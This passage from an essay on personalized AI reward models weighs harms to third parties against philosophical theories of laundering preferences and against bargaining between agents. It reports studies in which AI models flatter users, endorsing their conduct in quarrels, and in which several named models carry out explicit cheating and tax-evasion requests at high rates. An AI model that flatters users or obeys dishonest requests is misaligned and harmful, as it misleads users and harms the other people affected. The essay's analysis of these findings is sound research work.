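| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries, chosen for diverse values | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But personal reward models would learn from people judging answers for themselves, and Chatbot Arena is the collection closest to that. Its voters favored the more agreeable answer most clearly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is when agreement is likely to harm someone else. The three collections also contain different questions and answers, so the judges' role may not fully explain the differences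 between them.

### The other person in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery from AI models affects people's quarrels. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advice-givers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of them.

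These were ordinary shared models. Pooling seems to give much less protection to the other person in an everyday quarrel than to the target of a humiliating fake image, perhaps because annotators see only the user's account of the quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. Those who read the flattering reply were less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 21 percent in the second. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical assistant. Those who talked to the flattering assistant were 10 percent less willing to make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

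Participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues also report that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation and didn't track whether anyone apologized.

None of the assistants in these experiments had a personal model of the participant, but we can roughly estimate what personalization might add. Suppose a stored profile leads to 7 more undeserved endorsements per 100 conversations, and each one lowers the user's willingness to make amends by half a point on the seven-point scale. Average willingness would then fall by about 0.035 points. The real effect could be several times larger, since people return to their assistants and a reward model trained on one user's choices might lead to more flattery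 than a profile does. Still, existing shared models probably cause most of the harm that flattery now does to other people.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people request and how often people and AI agents carry out dishonest requests. In the main task, a standard test of honesty, participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6.

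In the first study, 597 people made their reports in one of four ways:

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| told a machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| chose example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results among those who did. People cheated more when they could get a false report without explicitly asking for one. The third row is the closest to a personal reward model, which also learns from examples, so a user could reward profitable dishonesty without ever asking for it. However, the participants picked one of three ready-made datasets rather than using a model that had learned their preferences over months.

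In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI agent. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between instructions written for humans and those written for AI. However, human and AI agents differed greatly in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time.

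In a tax task, participants earned money and declared their income, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross, so the charity received nothing if they declared nothing. AI agents carried out roughly 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest requests across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. People also asked for slightly more cheating from AI agents in the tax task, wanting them to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

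Adding an explicit ban on the specific lie to the user's instructions reduced compliance most, while general reminders about fairness reduced it less. Some of the risk may also decline without intervention, because 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The stakes were small, and newer models have replaced all four that were tested, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between human and machine obedience. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the assistants were obedient but not personalized.

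### Crowded markets

The evidence on crowding is more limited. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. AI agents improved the matches when they helped customers say what they wanted. But when every customer had an agent to contact contractors, the number of requests rose fivefold, the response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent.

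This is the job applicants' problem with much worse numbers, since flooding cost the applicants only a third of their payoff. The simulated customers lost more partly because contractors answered fewer requests in total. Where they had once answered 48 out of 100, they now answered 2 percent of 500, or 10. If they had kept up their old number of replies, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10 percent. How far real contractors would be overwhelmed depends on how cheaply they could filter requests, perhaps with agents of their own. (Charging a price recovered most of the loss in the simulation.)

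Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study of real scientists by Hao and colleagues, in which AI increased individual researchers' output and citations three to five times, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Each researcher had a good reason to use AI, but the narrower range harmed everyone who benefits from research into neglected subjects. This happened without personal models, and personal models that made each researcher more productive wouldn't obviously reverse it.

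### How shared models make writing more alike

Pooled models also affect people who don't use them. If millions of people write with the same assistant, their readers may get less variety, even if each writer is satisfied.

Gârbacea's figure of a nearly 70 percent increase in neutral essays comes from an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 access to a language model. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. The other 27 had the model write much of the text. Their essays were 68.9 percent more likely to stay neutral than those of people without access, and they also resembled each other closely. The experiment measured the effect of heavy use on a single essay, whereas Gârbacea described prolonged use.

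Participants chose how heavily to use the model, which weakens the comparison. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write for them. A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and asked three models to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in a similar direction. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when they were asked only to correct the grammar.

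These three models came from three different companies, so letting users choose between providers may do little to increase variety. Personal models might increase it more, but adapters that share one underlying model would probably share some of its habits. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test personal models, so their experiment can't show how much of the uniformity personalization would remove.

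Other studies mostly agree that AI help makes writing more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes several, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. By contrast, *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) found that among comments on the same divisive topics and from the same side, those written with AI help were slightly less similar to one another. Their average similarity was 0.30, against 0.33 for comments written without it, on a scale where 1 means the same wording. Uniformity seems to depend on how much of the writing people leave to the model.

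A shared model can also affect particular third parties. An automated detector classified about 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as written by language models. Abdulhai and colleagues found that, among about 9,000 papers with one human review and one AI review each, the AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average. A paper that happened to get an AI reviewer therefore had an advantage over a competing paper that didn't. The AI reviews also put less weight on clarity and importance than the human reviews did. Biases that differ between reviewers' assistants might partly cancel out across reviewers, but a bias that all the assistants share can't cancel out this way.

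### Personal assistants over time

Personal models could hold people's opinions in place even if they made writing more varied. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, and the assistant has an estimate M of them based on the user's past. There is also a set of values E that would suit current conditions best, and it changes over time. Leaving out friends and random variation for the moment, the model's equations are:

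change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, the assistant pulls the user toward its estimate with strength α, and the assistant updates that estimate at rate λ. If conditions (E) change at a steady speed v, the assistant's estimate (M) ends up trailing the user (V) by v/λ, and the user trails conditions by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). Without an assistant, the user would trail conditions by v/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the gap is three times as large. The user may not notice, because use of the assistant depends on how well it matches the user, not on how well either matches the world.

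The full model also includes friends, who pull each other toward their average values, so the assistants can affect people who don't use them. Suppose someone has no assistant, but their friends all have one and mostly know each other. If this person learns from friends and from experience at the same rate w, the gap between their values and current conditions settles at 2v/w, twice the v/w it would be if their friends had no assistants either. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, which nobody has yet measured in people.

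## Laundering preferences, in a sum and in a personal model

In the fake-image example, the user gained 3 and the target lost 10, and the source of the user's gain didn't matter. But many economists and philosophers would say the gain shouldn't count if the user simply enjoys seeing the target humiliated. They would launder the user's preferences, which means excluding the malicious ones before judging what is best. The philosopher Robert Goodin reprinted his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences* in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995).

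(Some writers on AI use the phrase for a system that plants its own aims in its users and then acts on them as if they were the users' own. The two meanings have little in common. The economists' filter removes preferences that people really have, while a manipulative system adds preferences they didn't have.)

The filter was proposed mostly for a planner who adds up everyone's utility. A personal reward model doesn't add up utilities, so it depends more on the filter, and some versions of the filter would do harm.

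### Harsanyi and Goodin on malice

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, whatever its source. Chang repeats an example from Sen that makes this look like a mistake. A government can tax a rich person to benefit a poor person, or it can let the poor person torture the rich person for pleasure. If the gains and losses are the same size in both cases, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer the tax.

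In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay reprinted in 1982, the economist John Harsanyi kept the sum of preferences but excluded those arising from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He thought our duty to help others rests on general goodwill. Goodwill toward X gives me a reason to help X, but it can't oblige me to help X hurt Y out of spite. In his view, the spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality".

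This is separate from correcting people's mistakes. Harsanyi also replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, but a calm, well-informed sadist would still want others to suffer. He admitted he had no general account of which interests are legitimate, and thought finding one would be a major advance.

Goodin compares two kinds of safeguard. Output filters, such as constitutional rights, block certain results however many people want them. Input filters exclude certain preferences from the count. Goodin thinks output filters aren't enough, because a government that counts people's pleasure in degrading others in a policy's favor has already insulted the victims, even if a right then blocks the policy.

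He offers five grounds for input filters:

- People's choices can misrepresent what they want, for instance when they lack information.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same.
- People have wishes about their own wishes, such as wanting to be less spiteful.
- Some wishes conflict with others that the same person holds without saying so. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on staying healthy.
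- The reason for counting preferences at all is sympathy with the people who hold them, and sympathy can't favor cruelty. (This is Harsanyi's argument.)

The first four arguments appeal to the person's own preferences, so the filter doesn't impose anyone else's values. But they work less well for a sadist who is well informed and content to be one. Goodin answers that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because people have a higher standing than dogs, so the sadist implicitly wants public policy to uphold that standing. But the sadist could consistently want everyone else to respect the victim while making an exception for himself. The filter therefore depends on Harsanyi's argument in the hardest cases.

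### Dworkin's wider filter

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding much more. As Chang explains, Dworkin called a wish to enjoy something oneself a personal preference, and a wish about what other people get an external one. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, which would exclude kind wishes for others as well as cruel ones.

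His reason was that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose four residents want a pool to swim in and five want a theater to go to. Two more would use neither, but they admire swimmers and support the pool, which wins by six to five. The theatergoers lose because two other people admire swimmers, even though more people would have used the theater.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992). Hart argued that double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. The two admirers each had one vote, so ignoring them would be "undercounting". He added that disinterested support from heterosexuals may well have been decisive when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967. Dworkin's rule would exclude that support along with the prejudiced opposition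 to reform.

I think Hart has the better argument in this exchange. He argued that if hostile external preferences are objectionable, the reason is their content, and that a preference isn't faulty merely because it is about other people. That favors a filter like Harsanyi's, which picks out preferences by their content, though Hart himself thought rights were needed to protect important liberties. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he still excludes external preferences on the grounds that they are incompatible with equal concern for everyone.

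Dworkin also argued that a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less rests on a political theory that competes with utilitarianism, so a utilitarian must reject that theory as false. Chang points out that this argument would exclude every rival theory, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's. He also sees no contradiction in a utilitarian who thinks a theory is false but counts the wishes of those who believe it. That position would be odd, though, because such a utilitarian would have to poll people's opinions about justice to find out what was just.

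Excluding kind wishes causes problems too. Arguments for welfare programs and charity can still rest on the wishes of the people who receive the help, since they want it for themselves. The lawyer Michael Winger therefore went too far when he objected, in a letter about one of Dworkin's articles, that such arguments must depend on external preferences. But a filter that ignored all moral motives would have stranger results. In Chang's example, environmentalists get satisfaction from recycling because they think it is right. A planner who ignored that satisfaction would see their effort as a waste and try to reduce it.

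Chang therefore leaves out only moral preferences about how other people live, and counts those about a person's own life. For example, a vegetarian's assistant can take her ethics into account when it suggests dinner.

The choice of filter can change the result a good deal. Bierbrauer imagines a planner who divides a cake between Harry, who is glad when Draco does well, and Draco, who is envious of Harry. To put numbers on this, suppose each one's enjoyment of his own share is its square root. Harry adds 0.3 times Draco's enjoyment to his own utility, and Draco subtracts 0.3 times Harry's. The division with the highest total depends on what the planner counts:

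| What the planner counts | Harry's share | Draco's share |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 22% | 78% |
| everything except envy | 37% | 63% |
| only enjoyment of one's own share | 50% | 50% |

Counting everything rewards Draco for his envy and penalizes Harry for his kindness. Removing only the envy, as Harsanyi's list requires, still leaves Harry with the smaller share, and it takes Dworkin's filter to get an equal split. (Chang notes that Harsanyi later came round to excluding all external preferences.)

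### Hare's defense of counting everything

Hare, also a utilitarian, saw no need for a filter. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, published in the same 1982 collection as Harsanyi's essay, he held that it is "perfectly all right to allow weight to bad desires" because they will almost never prevail. He argued that the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even be cured, and that letting sadists have their way has enormous side effects. Hare conceded that a Nazi's desire should prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire.

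Chang answers that nobody needs an unusually intense desire if there are enough people with ordinary ones. For any level of enjoyment and any amount of suffering, some ratio of persecutors to victims makes the sum come out in favor of persecution. The fake image illustrates this. Suppose that several people would each get 3 from seeing it, out of malice, and that the target would still lose 10:

| People who enjoy it | Total, counting malice fully | Total, counting it at half | Total, leaving it out |
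|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −8.5 | −10 |
| 3 | −1 | −5.5 | −10 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | −10 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.5 | −10 |

If malice counts fully, the sum comes out against the image for up to three people and in favor of it for four or more. Counting malice at half strength only raises the threshold to seven. As with nosy preferences, a partial discount fails once enough people hold the preference, so Chang concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude these preferences altogether.

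Hare would call large crowds of sadists unrealistic. He thought that our moral intuitions developed to deal with cases we are likely to meet, so a theory needn't match them in cases that never happen. Chang replies that even if these cases are unusual, Hare hasn't shown that our intuitions about them are wrong. Chang also gives less unusual cases, such as close decisions about segregation or immigration in which counting prejudice could change the outcome. Large crowds are also realistic online. If a thousand viewers each gain 0.02 from a stranger's humiliation, their enjoyment adds up to 20, twice the target's loss.

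### What changes when there is no sum

In every row of that table, the target's −10 counts against the image. A personal reward model leaves out the target's score. It gives the image 3 and a refusal 0, so the image scores higher even if only one sadist wants it.

Hare's reasons for tolerating bad desires don't apply to a personal model. He could count the sadist's desire because he also counted the victim's, which was normally stronger. A personal model leaves out the victim's desire, and it counts the side effects of cruelty only if the user suffers them. His point about substitutes has some force, because an assistant could offer the sadist something equally enjoyable that hurts nobody. But the model scores both options only by what the user gets from them, so it wouldn't rank the substitute higher. Hare also offers the reassurance that extreme fanatics are rare, but in a personal model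 an ordinary user with a grudge is enough to cause the problem.

So a personal model needs a filter for malice more than a sum does, but Dworkin's wider filter would be dangerous. Suppose a user would get 3 units of amusement from the image but also cares about the target, and gives the target's loss of 10 a weight of 0.4. The image is then worth 3 − 4 = −1 to this user, who won't ask for it. Dworkin's filter removes all external preferences, including the concern for the target, so the image is worth 3 again.

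Removing that concern from a sum does little damage, because the target's own loss still counts. The total is −11 with the user's concern and −7 without it, so the image is rejected either way. The sum could be said to count the target's loss twice, once directly and again through the user's sympathy. A personal model counts the loss only once, through the user's sympathy, so a filter that removes sympathy leaves the loss out entirely.

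Goodin's grounds for laundering preferences also apply differently to a personal model. The grounds that appeal to a person's own wishes still apply to users who wish they were less spiteful, since they may welcome an assistant that ignores their spite. An agreement to give up cruel images would suit most people too, since anyone who makes one and is the target of another ends up 7 worse off. But that agreement would be among many people, and a developer can't tell from one user's preference data whether the others have made it.

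Harsanyi's argument also applies to the developer. Whatever reason a company has to serve its users, goodwill toward them doesn't require it to help them hurt someone out of spite. Users could hardly claim they were wronged if it declined.

Personal models also remove a kind of laundering that people do themselves. Goodin observes that people tend to suppress their selfish wishes when they make decisions together. He reports that Thai villagers told anthropologists how they planned to vote on public works, but many voted differently after the village meeting. During the meeting, the good of the community had come to matter more to them. He also argues that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose almost nothing by voting on principle.

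Annotators, who judge strangers' requests partly as bystanders, are in a similar position. Users who train their own models cast the only vote and get what they vote for. If Goodin is right about voters, we should expect the same person to show worse preferences as a user than as an annotator. This is a guess about AI, since his evidence comes from villages and elections.

### Russell's model of caring about others

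To apply the filter, we need to separate the antisocial part of a preference from the rest. Russell provides a simple way to write this in *Human Compatible*. Suppose that the user is A and the other person is B. Then A's utility is

U(A) = w(A) + c × w(B)

where w(A) and w(B) are the two people's own welfare and c measures how much A cares about B. If c is positive, A is glad when B does well, and if it is zero, A is indifferent. If it is negative, A is glad when B does badly. Russell quotes Harsanyi's argument against helping people to hurt others and thinks that designers of AI systems could cautiously follow it.

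The image doesn't improve the sadist's own welfare directly, and it changes the target's by −10. If c is −0.3, the sadist's utility changes by

0 + (−0.3) × (−10) = 3

which is the gain we started with. The filter sets negative values of c to zero and leaves positive values alone. The sadist's gain becomes 0 + 0 × (−10) = 0.

In a sum, the image would now score −10 and be clearly rejected. In the personal model, the image and a refusal both score 0, so the filter produces only a tie. Suppose the shared model, before any personal training, makes such images for 1 percent of requests. Training on the unfiltered reward raises this to 17 percent with β = 1 and 99 percent with β = 3. Training on the filtered reward leaves it at 1 percent for any β. The filter stops personal training from making the assistant crueler, but any restraint the assistant shows comes from the shared model and the people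 whose feedback shaped it.

A tie is also easy to break. If the sadist gets 0.5 of harmless amusement from the image on top of the malicious pleasure, the filter rightly keeps that 0.5. With β = 10, the assistant then makes the image 60 percent of the time. The same 0.5 would only raise the sum from −10 to −9.5.

### When there is no malice to remove

Suppose the user feels nothing about the target but can sell the image to a gossip site for money worth 3. Then w(A) rises by 3 and c is zero, so the filter changes nothing and the target still loses 10. The result is the same if the user thinks the picture is funny and hasn't considered how the target will feel. If the motives are mixed, with 2 of the 3 coming from money and 1 from spite, the filter lowers the image's score to 2, which is still higher than the score of a refusal.

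Dworkin's filter has the same gap. Hart notes that it would count a white man's wish to keep black people out of law school if he wanted only to improve his own chances of getting in. The excluded applicants are no better off because his motive is ambition instead of contempt. Hart makes the same point about freedom of speech, which may need protection from people who want to suppress it for their own prosperity or security. Removing every external preference from the sum would still leave those wishes in it.

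The two job applicants are indifferent to each other's payoffs (c = 0), so there is no malice to filter. Both still flood employers with applications, because each gains 1 by doing so, while the other loses 2 as a side effect. If A disliked B, with c at −0.3, flooding would be worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 to A. The filter would reduce this to 1, and A would still flood employers.

To stop A, we would have to raise c above 0.5, which would add to A's model a concern for B that A doesn't have. That may be a good idea, but it is a different policy from laundering and much harder to present as respect for A's preferences.

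### Telling malice from other motives

So far we have assumed that we know how much of each gain is malicious. A personal reward model starts from comparisons, which reveal only a total. Take a sadist with c at −0.3 and a gossip seller with c at 0, whose customers pay more for crueler pictures:

| Image | Target's loss | Worth to the sadist | Worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| mildly unflattering | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
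| embarrassing | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| humiliating | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The two users would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so their reward models would be identical, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer would need cases in which the crueler option isn't the more profitable one, such as a cruel picture that nobody will buy. A single user's few comparisons are unlikely to include any. Estimating c also requires a figure for the target's loss, which the user's choices don't reveal.

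Dworkin faced this problem with elections. Chang quotes his remark that democracy cannot separate the "personal and external components" of the preferences people reveal by voting. Dworkin therefore wanted rights that protect certain liberties whatever the majority's motives. In Goodin's terms, he gave up on filtering the inputs, here votes, and used an output filter instead.

Splitting the reward into universal and individual parts, as Gârbacea describes, doesn't solve this, because the split separates common tastes from unusual ones, and malicious tastes can be either. If most users enjoy gossip about celebrities, that enjoyment will end up in the universal part, and a harmless liking for answers in verse will end up in the individual part.

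A more promising approach would adapt the scheme that gives each user a set of weights on shared components. The developer could add a component for harm to other people, on which the humiliating image would rate 10. The sadist's choices would give harm a weight of 0.3, but the developer could forbid weights above zero on that component. Users who dislike harm would keep their negative weights, so the rule wouldn't suppress sympathy the way Dworkin's filter does.

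If the model had no component for money, the seller's choices would also produce a weight of 0.3 on harm, and the developer would reset that to zero too. This would protect the target from both users, but it would do so by misclassifying greed as malice. The same error could affect a consumer journalist, whose most valuable stories tend to be the ones that most damage dishonest companies. Adding more components would reduce such errors, but the developer would then no longer remove the seller's motive. Someone would also have to rate the harm, and if a panel of annotators did so, the developer would be pooling judgments again.

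Users who know about the filter can also hide their motives. Goodin considers a mild version of his proposal in which a legislature bans openly racist arguments from its debates, much as parliaments already ban insults between members. He grants that racist laws could still pass with other justifications, and that the ban would be "a polite fiction". He defends it anyway because public insults are themselves harmful. An assistant that refuses only when the user admits to a cruel purpose would be as easy to evade, and its rule would do less good. The request is private, so politer wording doesn't help the target, who is harmed by the image.

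### Envy and status

Harsanyi put envy on the same list as sadism, but it is harder to remove, because people's own success and their standing relative to others are often the same thing. Russell models envy as unhappiness when the other person is ahead, and pride as happiness at being ahead oneself. If E and P measure their strength, A's utility is

U(A) = w(A) + c × w(B) − E × (w(B) − w(A)) + P × (w(A) − w(B))

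Collecting the terms gives

U(A) = (1 + E + P) × w(A) + (c − E − P) × w(B)

If c is zero and E and P add up to 0.3, this becomes 1.3 × w(A) − 0.3 × w(B). B's welfare has the same coefficient, −0.3, as in the sadist's case, even though A may be an ordinary person who likes to do better than a colleague.

The filter can set the −0.3 to zero, which leaves A with 1.3 × w(A), or remove envy and pride completely, which leaves w(A). The choice matters in a sum, because a coefficient of 1.3 gives a proud person's welfare more weight than other people's. It hardly matters in a personal model, because multiplying every score by 1.3 doesn't change which answer ranks first, although it slightly strengthens the effect of training.

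Suppose that A wants help winning a promotion that is worth 3 and that B will otherwise get. Before filtering, winning is worth 1.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.8 to A. After filtering, it is worth 3.9 or 3, so the assistant still helps, as most people would want. If A instead asks for help ruining B's presentation when no promotion is at stake, and this would cost B 3, the request is worth 0.9 before filtering and nothing afterward. The filter separates ambition from spite quite well in these two cases. But if ruining the presentation is how A would get the promotion, w(A) rises by 3, so the sabotage still has positive value after filtering.

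It is also unclear what belongs in w(A). Someone who wins a chess tournament enjoys a victory that consists of other people losing. Chang notices this difficulty in Dworkin's distinction, since every external preference can be redescribed as a personal one if the "goods" people want for themselves can include getting their way about other people. He suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only people's own sensory and physical experiences. That would exclude the sadist's preferences, but also much of what people want from careers, sports and clothes.

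Utilitarians disagree on whether envy should count in a sum. Hare counts it, because inequality tends to produce envy and hatred, and the unhappiness they cause is a reason for a more equal society. Harsanyi's filter would remove that reason. For a personal assistant, though, counting envy has little to do with equality. With the coefficients above, raising A's welfare by 1 is worth 1.3 to A, and lowering B's by 5 is worth 1.5. An assistant that could do only one would hurt B, even if B was already poorer than A.

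### Motives and effects

The definitions of an externality from Pigou to Korinek and Balwit concern what happens to other people. None of them requires malice. Laundering selects preferences by motive, so it can match the problem of third-party harm only where motives and effects coincide, and often they don't:

| | Someone else loses | Nobody else loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious motive** | a humiliating image made out of spite | a revenge story that only the user reads |
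| **Other motive** | the same image made for money; flooding employers | a terse answer to a tax question |

The two versions of the filter treat the revenge story differently. Russell's formula keeps the user's enjoyment, because the hated person's welfare doesn't change and the enjoyment counts as the user's own welfare. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would seem to remove it. Removing it might be a mistake even from the point of view of potential victims, since a private story could be the sort of substitute pleasure that Hare thought would keep a sadist from hurting anyone.

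The filter can also remove the motive for something useful. Suppose a customer cheated by a builder wants to publish an honest review, purely to see the builder suffer. The builder loses 10, the customer gets 3 from that loss, and future customers save 15. A sum that leaves out the spite still favors the review by 5. In the customer's personal model, spite was the only reason for the review, so filtering it out leaves the assistant with no reason to help.

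If we instead filtered by effects and removed every preference whose satisfaction makes someone else worse off, a personal model would have almost nothing left to learn. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell point out, in a passage that Chang quotes, that "virtually any taste may have third-party effects". For example, a popular taste for music makes musical people richer relative to everyone else, even though the listeners aren't thinking about those other people. We would therefore have to decide which effects are serious enough to matter and who should give way to whom.

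## Bargaining and prices between users' assistants

Perhaps nobody has to make those decisions for other people. If A's assistant does something that bothers B, B's assistant could offer A money to stop, or A's could offer B money to put up with it. Whoever cares more would get their way, and both would be better off than without a deal. This is the best answer defenders of personal models have. It needs no pooled reward model and no judgment about anyone's motives, and each assistant can stay entirely loyal to its own user.

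### Coase's argument

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, earlier economists accepted Pigou's view that the government should stop or tax a rancher whose cattle destroy a farmer's crops. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that this view was incomplete. In a passage that Teaching American History reprints, he calls the problem one of "a reciprocal nature". Protecting the farmer harms the rancher, so we have to decide which of them may harm the other.

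Suppose the cattle destroy crops worth $100 and a fence would cost $60. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he builds the fence because it is cheaper. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $80 to build it, and both come out $20 ahead. If the fence cost $150, nobody would build it under either rule, and accepting the crop damage would be efficient.

According to FindLaw's entry on the argument, its main conditions are that the law defines who is liable and that bargaining costs nothing. The two parties then produce the same total value whoever is liable, and the law affects only who pays. Real bargaining is often expensive. A factory can't negotiate with ten thousand households the way a farmer can with a rancher next door, so governments usually make a rule for everyone instead.

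### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) argues that personal AI agents could make bargaining easy enough for cases like the factory's. (Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) An agent that knows its user well could find the other people involved, negotiate with their agents and check that everyone keeps to the deal within a second or so.

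His main example is a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent sets a price for diesel trucks, and the agent planning a truck's route compares that price with the cost of a detour. If paying is cheaper, the truck comes through and the residents receive a "clean air fee". If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. A ban on traffic would block essential and frivolous trips alike.

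Bargaining would also help the two job applicants. If their assistants can sign a binding contract in which each agrees not to flood employers as long as the other doesn't, A and B get 3 each instead of 2. The contract doesn't require them to care about each other or exchange money.

The contract is harder to arrange with 1,001 applicants. If it takes effect once 900 have signed, everybody would like to be among the 101 who haven't, because they can keep flooding while the others hold back. If it takes effect only when all 1,001 have signed, each applicant has a reason to sign, but if one refuses, the other 1,000 lose a point each. An applicant who sees this could demand almost 1,000 points to sign.

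Krier discusses such holdouts using the example of a developer who needs every homeowner's consent to put up an ugly building. He suggests that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says that owners then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price anyway.

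That is true only if an owner's figure can't affect the price. Suppose a developer needs three owners to agree to a building worth 75 to the developer, and the owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. These add up to 60, so a deal could benefit everyone. If the highest figure sets the price for all three, the developer would have to pay 90 and would walk away. With a developer willing to pay more, the third owner could gain by saying 40. If the developer instead offers a fixed 25 each, nobody gains by lying, but the third owner refuses and the building doesn't go up. The software can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but some worthwhile deals will fail.

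Krier's other remedy is to charge people for the prices they claim. An owner who says they would need $10 million to consent would pay a regular tax on that amount. Krier would also make a group that vetoes a project compensate everyone the veto harms, such as people facing higher rents. These charges would discourage bluffing, but they would also fall on people who sincerely object. They weaken the right to say no that the homeowners started with.

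### Unequal agents, unequal money

If agents do the bargaining, people with better agents may get better deals. Anthropic tested this in December 2025, when versions of its Claude model traded belongings for 69 employees in a week-long experiment. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that stronger models did get better deals. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The deals totaled a little over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the advantage was more than a tenth of the average price. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals.

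Benzell and Fradkin put this worry to Krier in a 2026 interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He guessed that the advantage would shrink, since beyond some point a better model may not get a better deal, but he said he didn't know this empirically. His essay proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as they provide public defenders, or give everyone vouchers for computing power.

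A good agent still can't offer money its user doesn't have. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people will pay, and that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs cash. So for questions such as a neighborhood's character, he would have agents vote with equal weight instead of bidding. That may well be fairer, but it means aggregating preferences again, which bargaining was meant to replace. If three neighbors had preferences like those of A, B and C, every option could still lose to another by majority vote.

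Enforcement is the other practical difficulty. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a neutral account holds a payment until both sides have done what they promised, along with reputation systems and, as a last resort, courts. A commenter on the essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, objected that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system. Even without such cheating, some promises are easier to check than others. A sensor can confirm that a truck took a detour, but it is hard to confirm that a user has deleted every copy of an image and won't make another.

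### Pricing the fake image

In the fake-image example, the user gains 3 from the image and the target loses 10. The bargaining depends on the entitlement, meaning the right each person starts with.

If the user is entitled to make the image, the target has to pay to stop it. The user won't accept less than 3 and the target won't pay more than 10, so they can agree on any price in between. If they split the difference, the target pays 6.5.

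If the target is entitled to be left alone, the user has to buy permission. The user will offer at most 3 and the target wants at least 10, so they make no deal.

| | User's payoff | Target's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User holds the right, target pays 6.5, no image | 6.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Target holds the right, no deal, no image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User holds the right, target can pay only 2, image made | 3 | −10 | −7 |

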